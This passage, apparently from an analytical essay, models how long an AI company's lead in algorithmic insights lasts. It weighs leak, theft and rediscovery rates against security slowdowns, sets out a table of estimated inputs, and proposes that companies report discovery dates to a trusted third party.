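In this model the company's lead stays the same when the fractional slowdown equals leaks' share of the total loss rate, which here is 0.3/1.4, or 21%. If leaks occurred at only 0.1 a year, they would make up 8% of the total, and a 10% slowdown would shrink the lead. If they occurred at 3 a year, as Aschenbrenner's view of security in 2024 might suggest, even a 70% slowdown would increase the lead.

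This measures only the lead. The company's own models would still improve more slowly, a drawback for anyone who values the progress itself. A company could limit the slowdown by applying strict measures only to its most valuable insights, but it would have to recognise them early. Many engineers may also need to know an insight to use it, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that wider access makes a leak more likely.

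### Measured inputs and guesses

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training computing power | Fivefold a year | Estimated from past models |
| Algorithmic progress | Threefold a year | Estimated from language models of 2012–2023 |
| Time to follow a public hint | 4.3 months | Release dates in one case |
| Share of AI research that AI leads | 26% | One company's figure, graded by its own models |
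| Share of a follower's progress from diffusion | 81% | Calculated from an assumed lag and catch-up time |
| Number of capable rivals | 6 | Rough judgement |
| Rediscovery rate per rival | 0.15 a year | Guess |
| Leaks and theft | 0.3 a year | Guess |
| Inference from products | 0.2 a year | Guess |

The estimate that rivals would take about three to five months to match the capability gained from a twofold saving rests mostly on the first two rows. It is therefore better supported than the 8.6-month estimate for rediscovering the insight itself, which depends entirely on the last four rows. Even the measured growth rates are averages over past years and may not hold for a particular rival.

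AI companies could measure the rediscovery rate much better than outsiders can. Each company knows when it found its own insights and could note when a rival's paper or product revealed the same insight. Companies could give these dates to a trusted third party, which would look for matches and publish only the totals. The third party would also have to count insights that nobody else had found, and ask about leaks and staff moves to separate rediscovery from copying. As a simpler start, Buck suggests surveying AI company staff about how far ahead their inside knowledge puts them.
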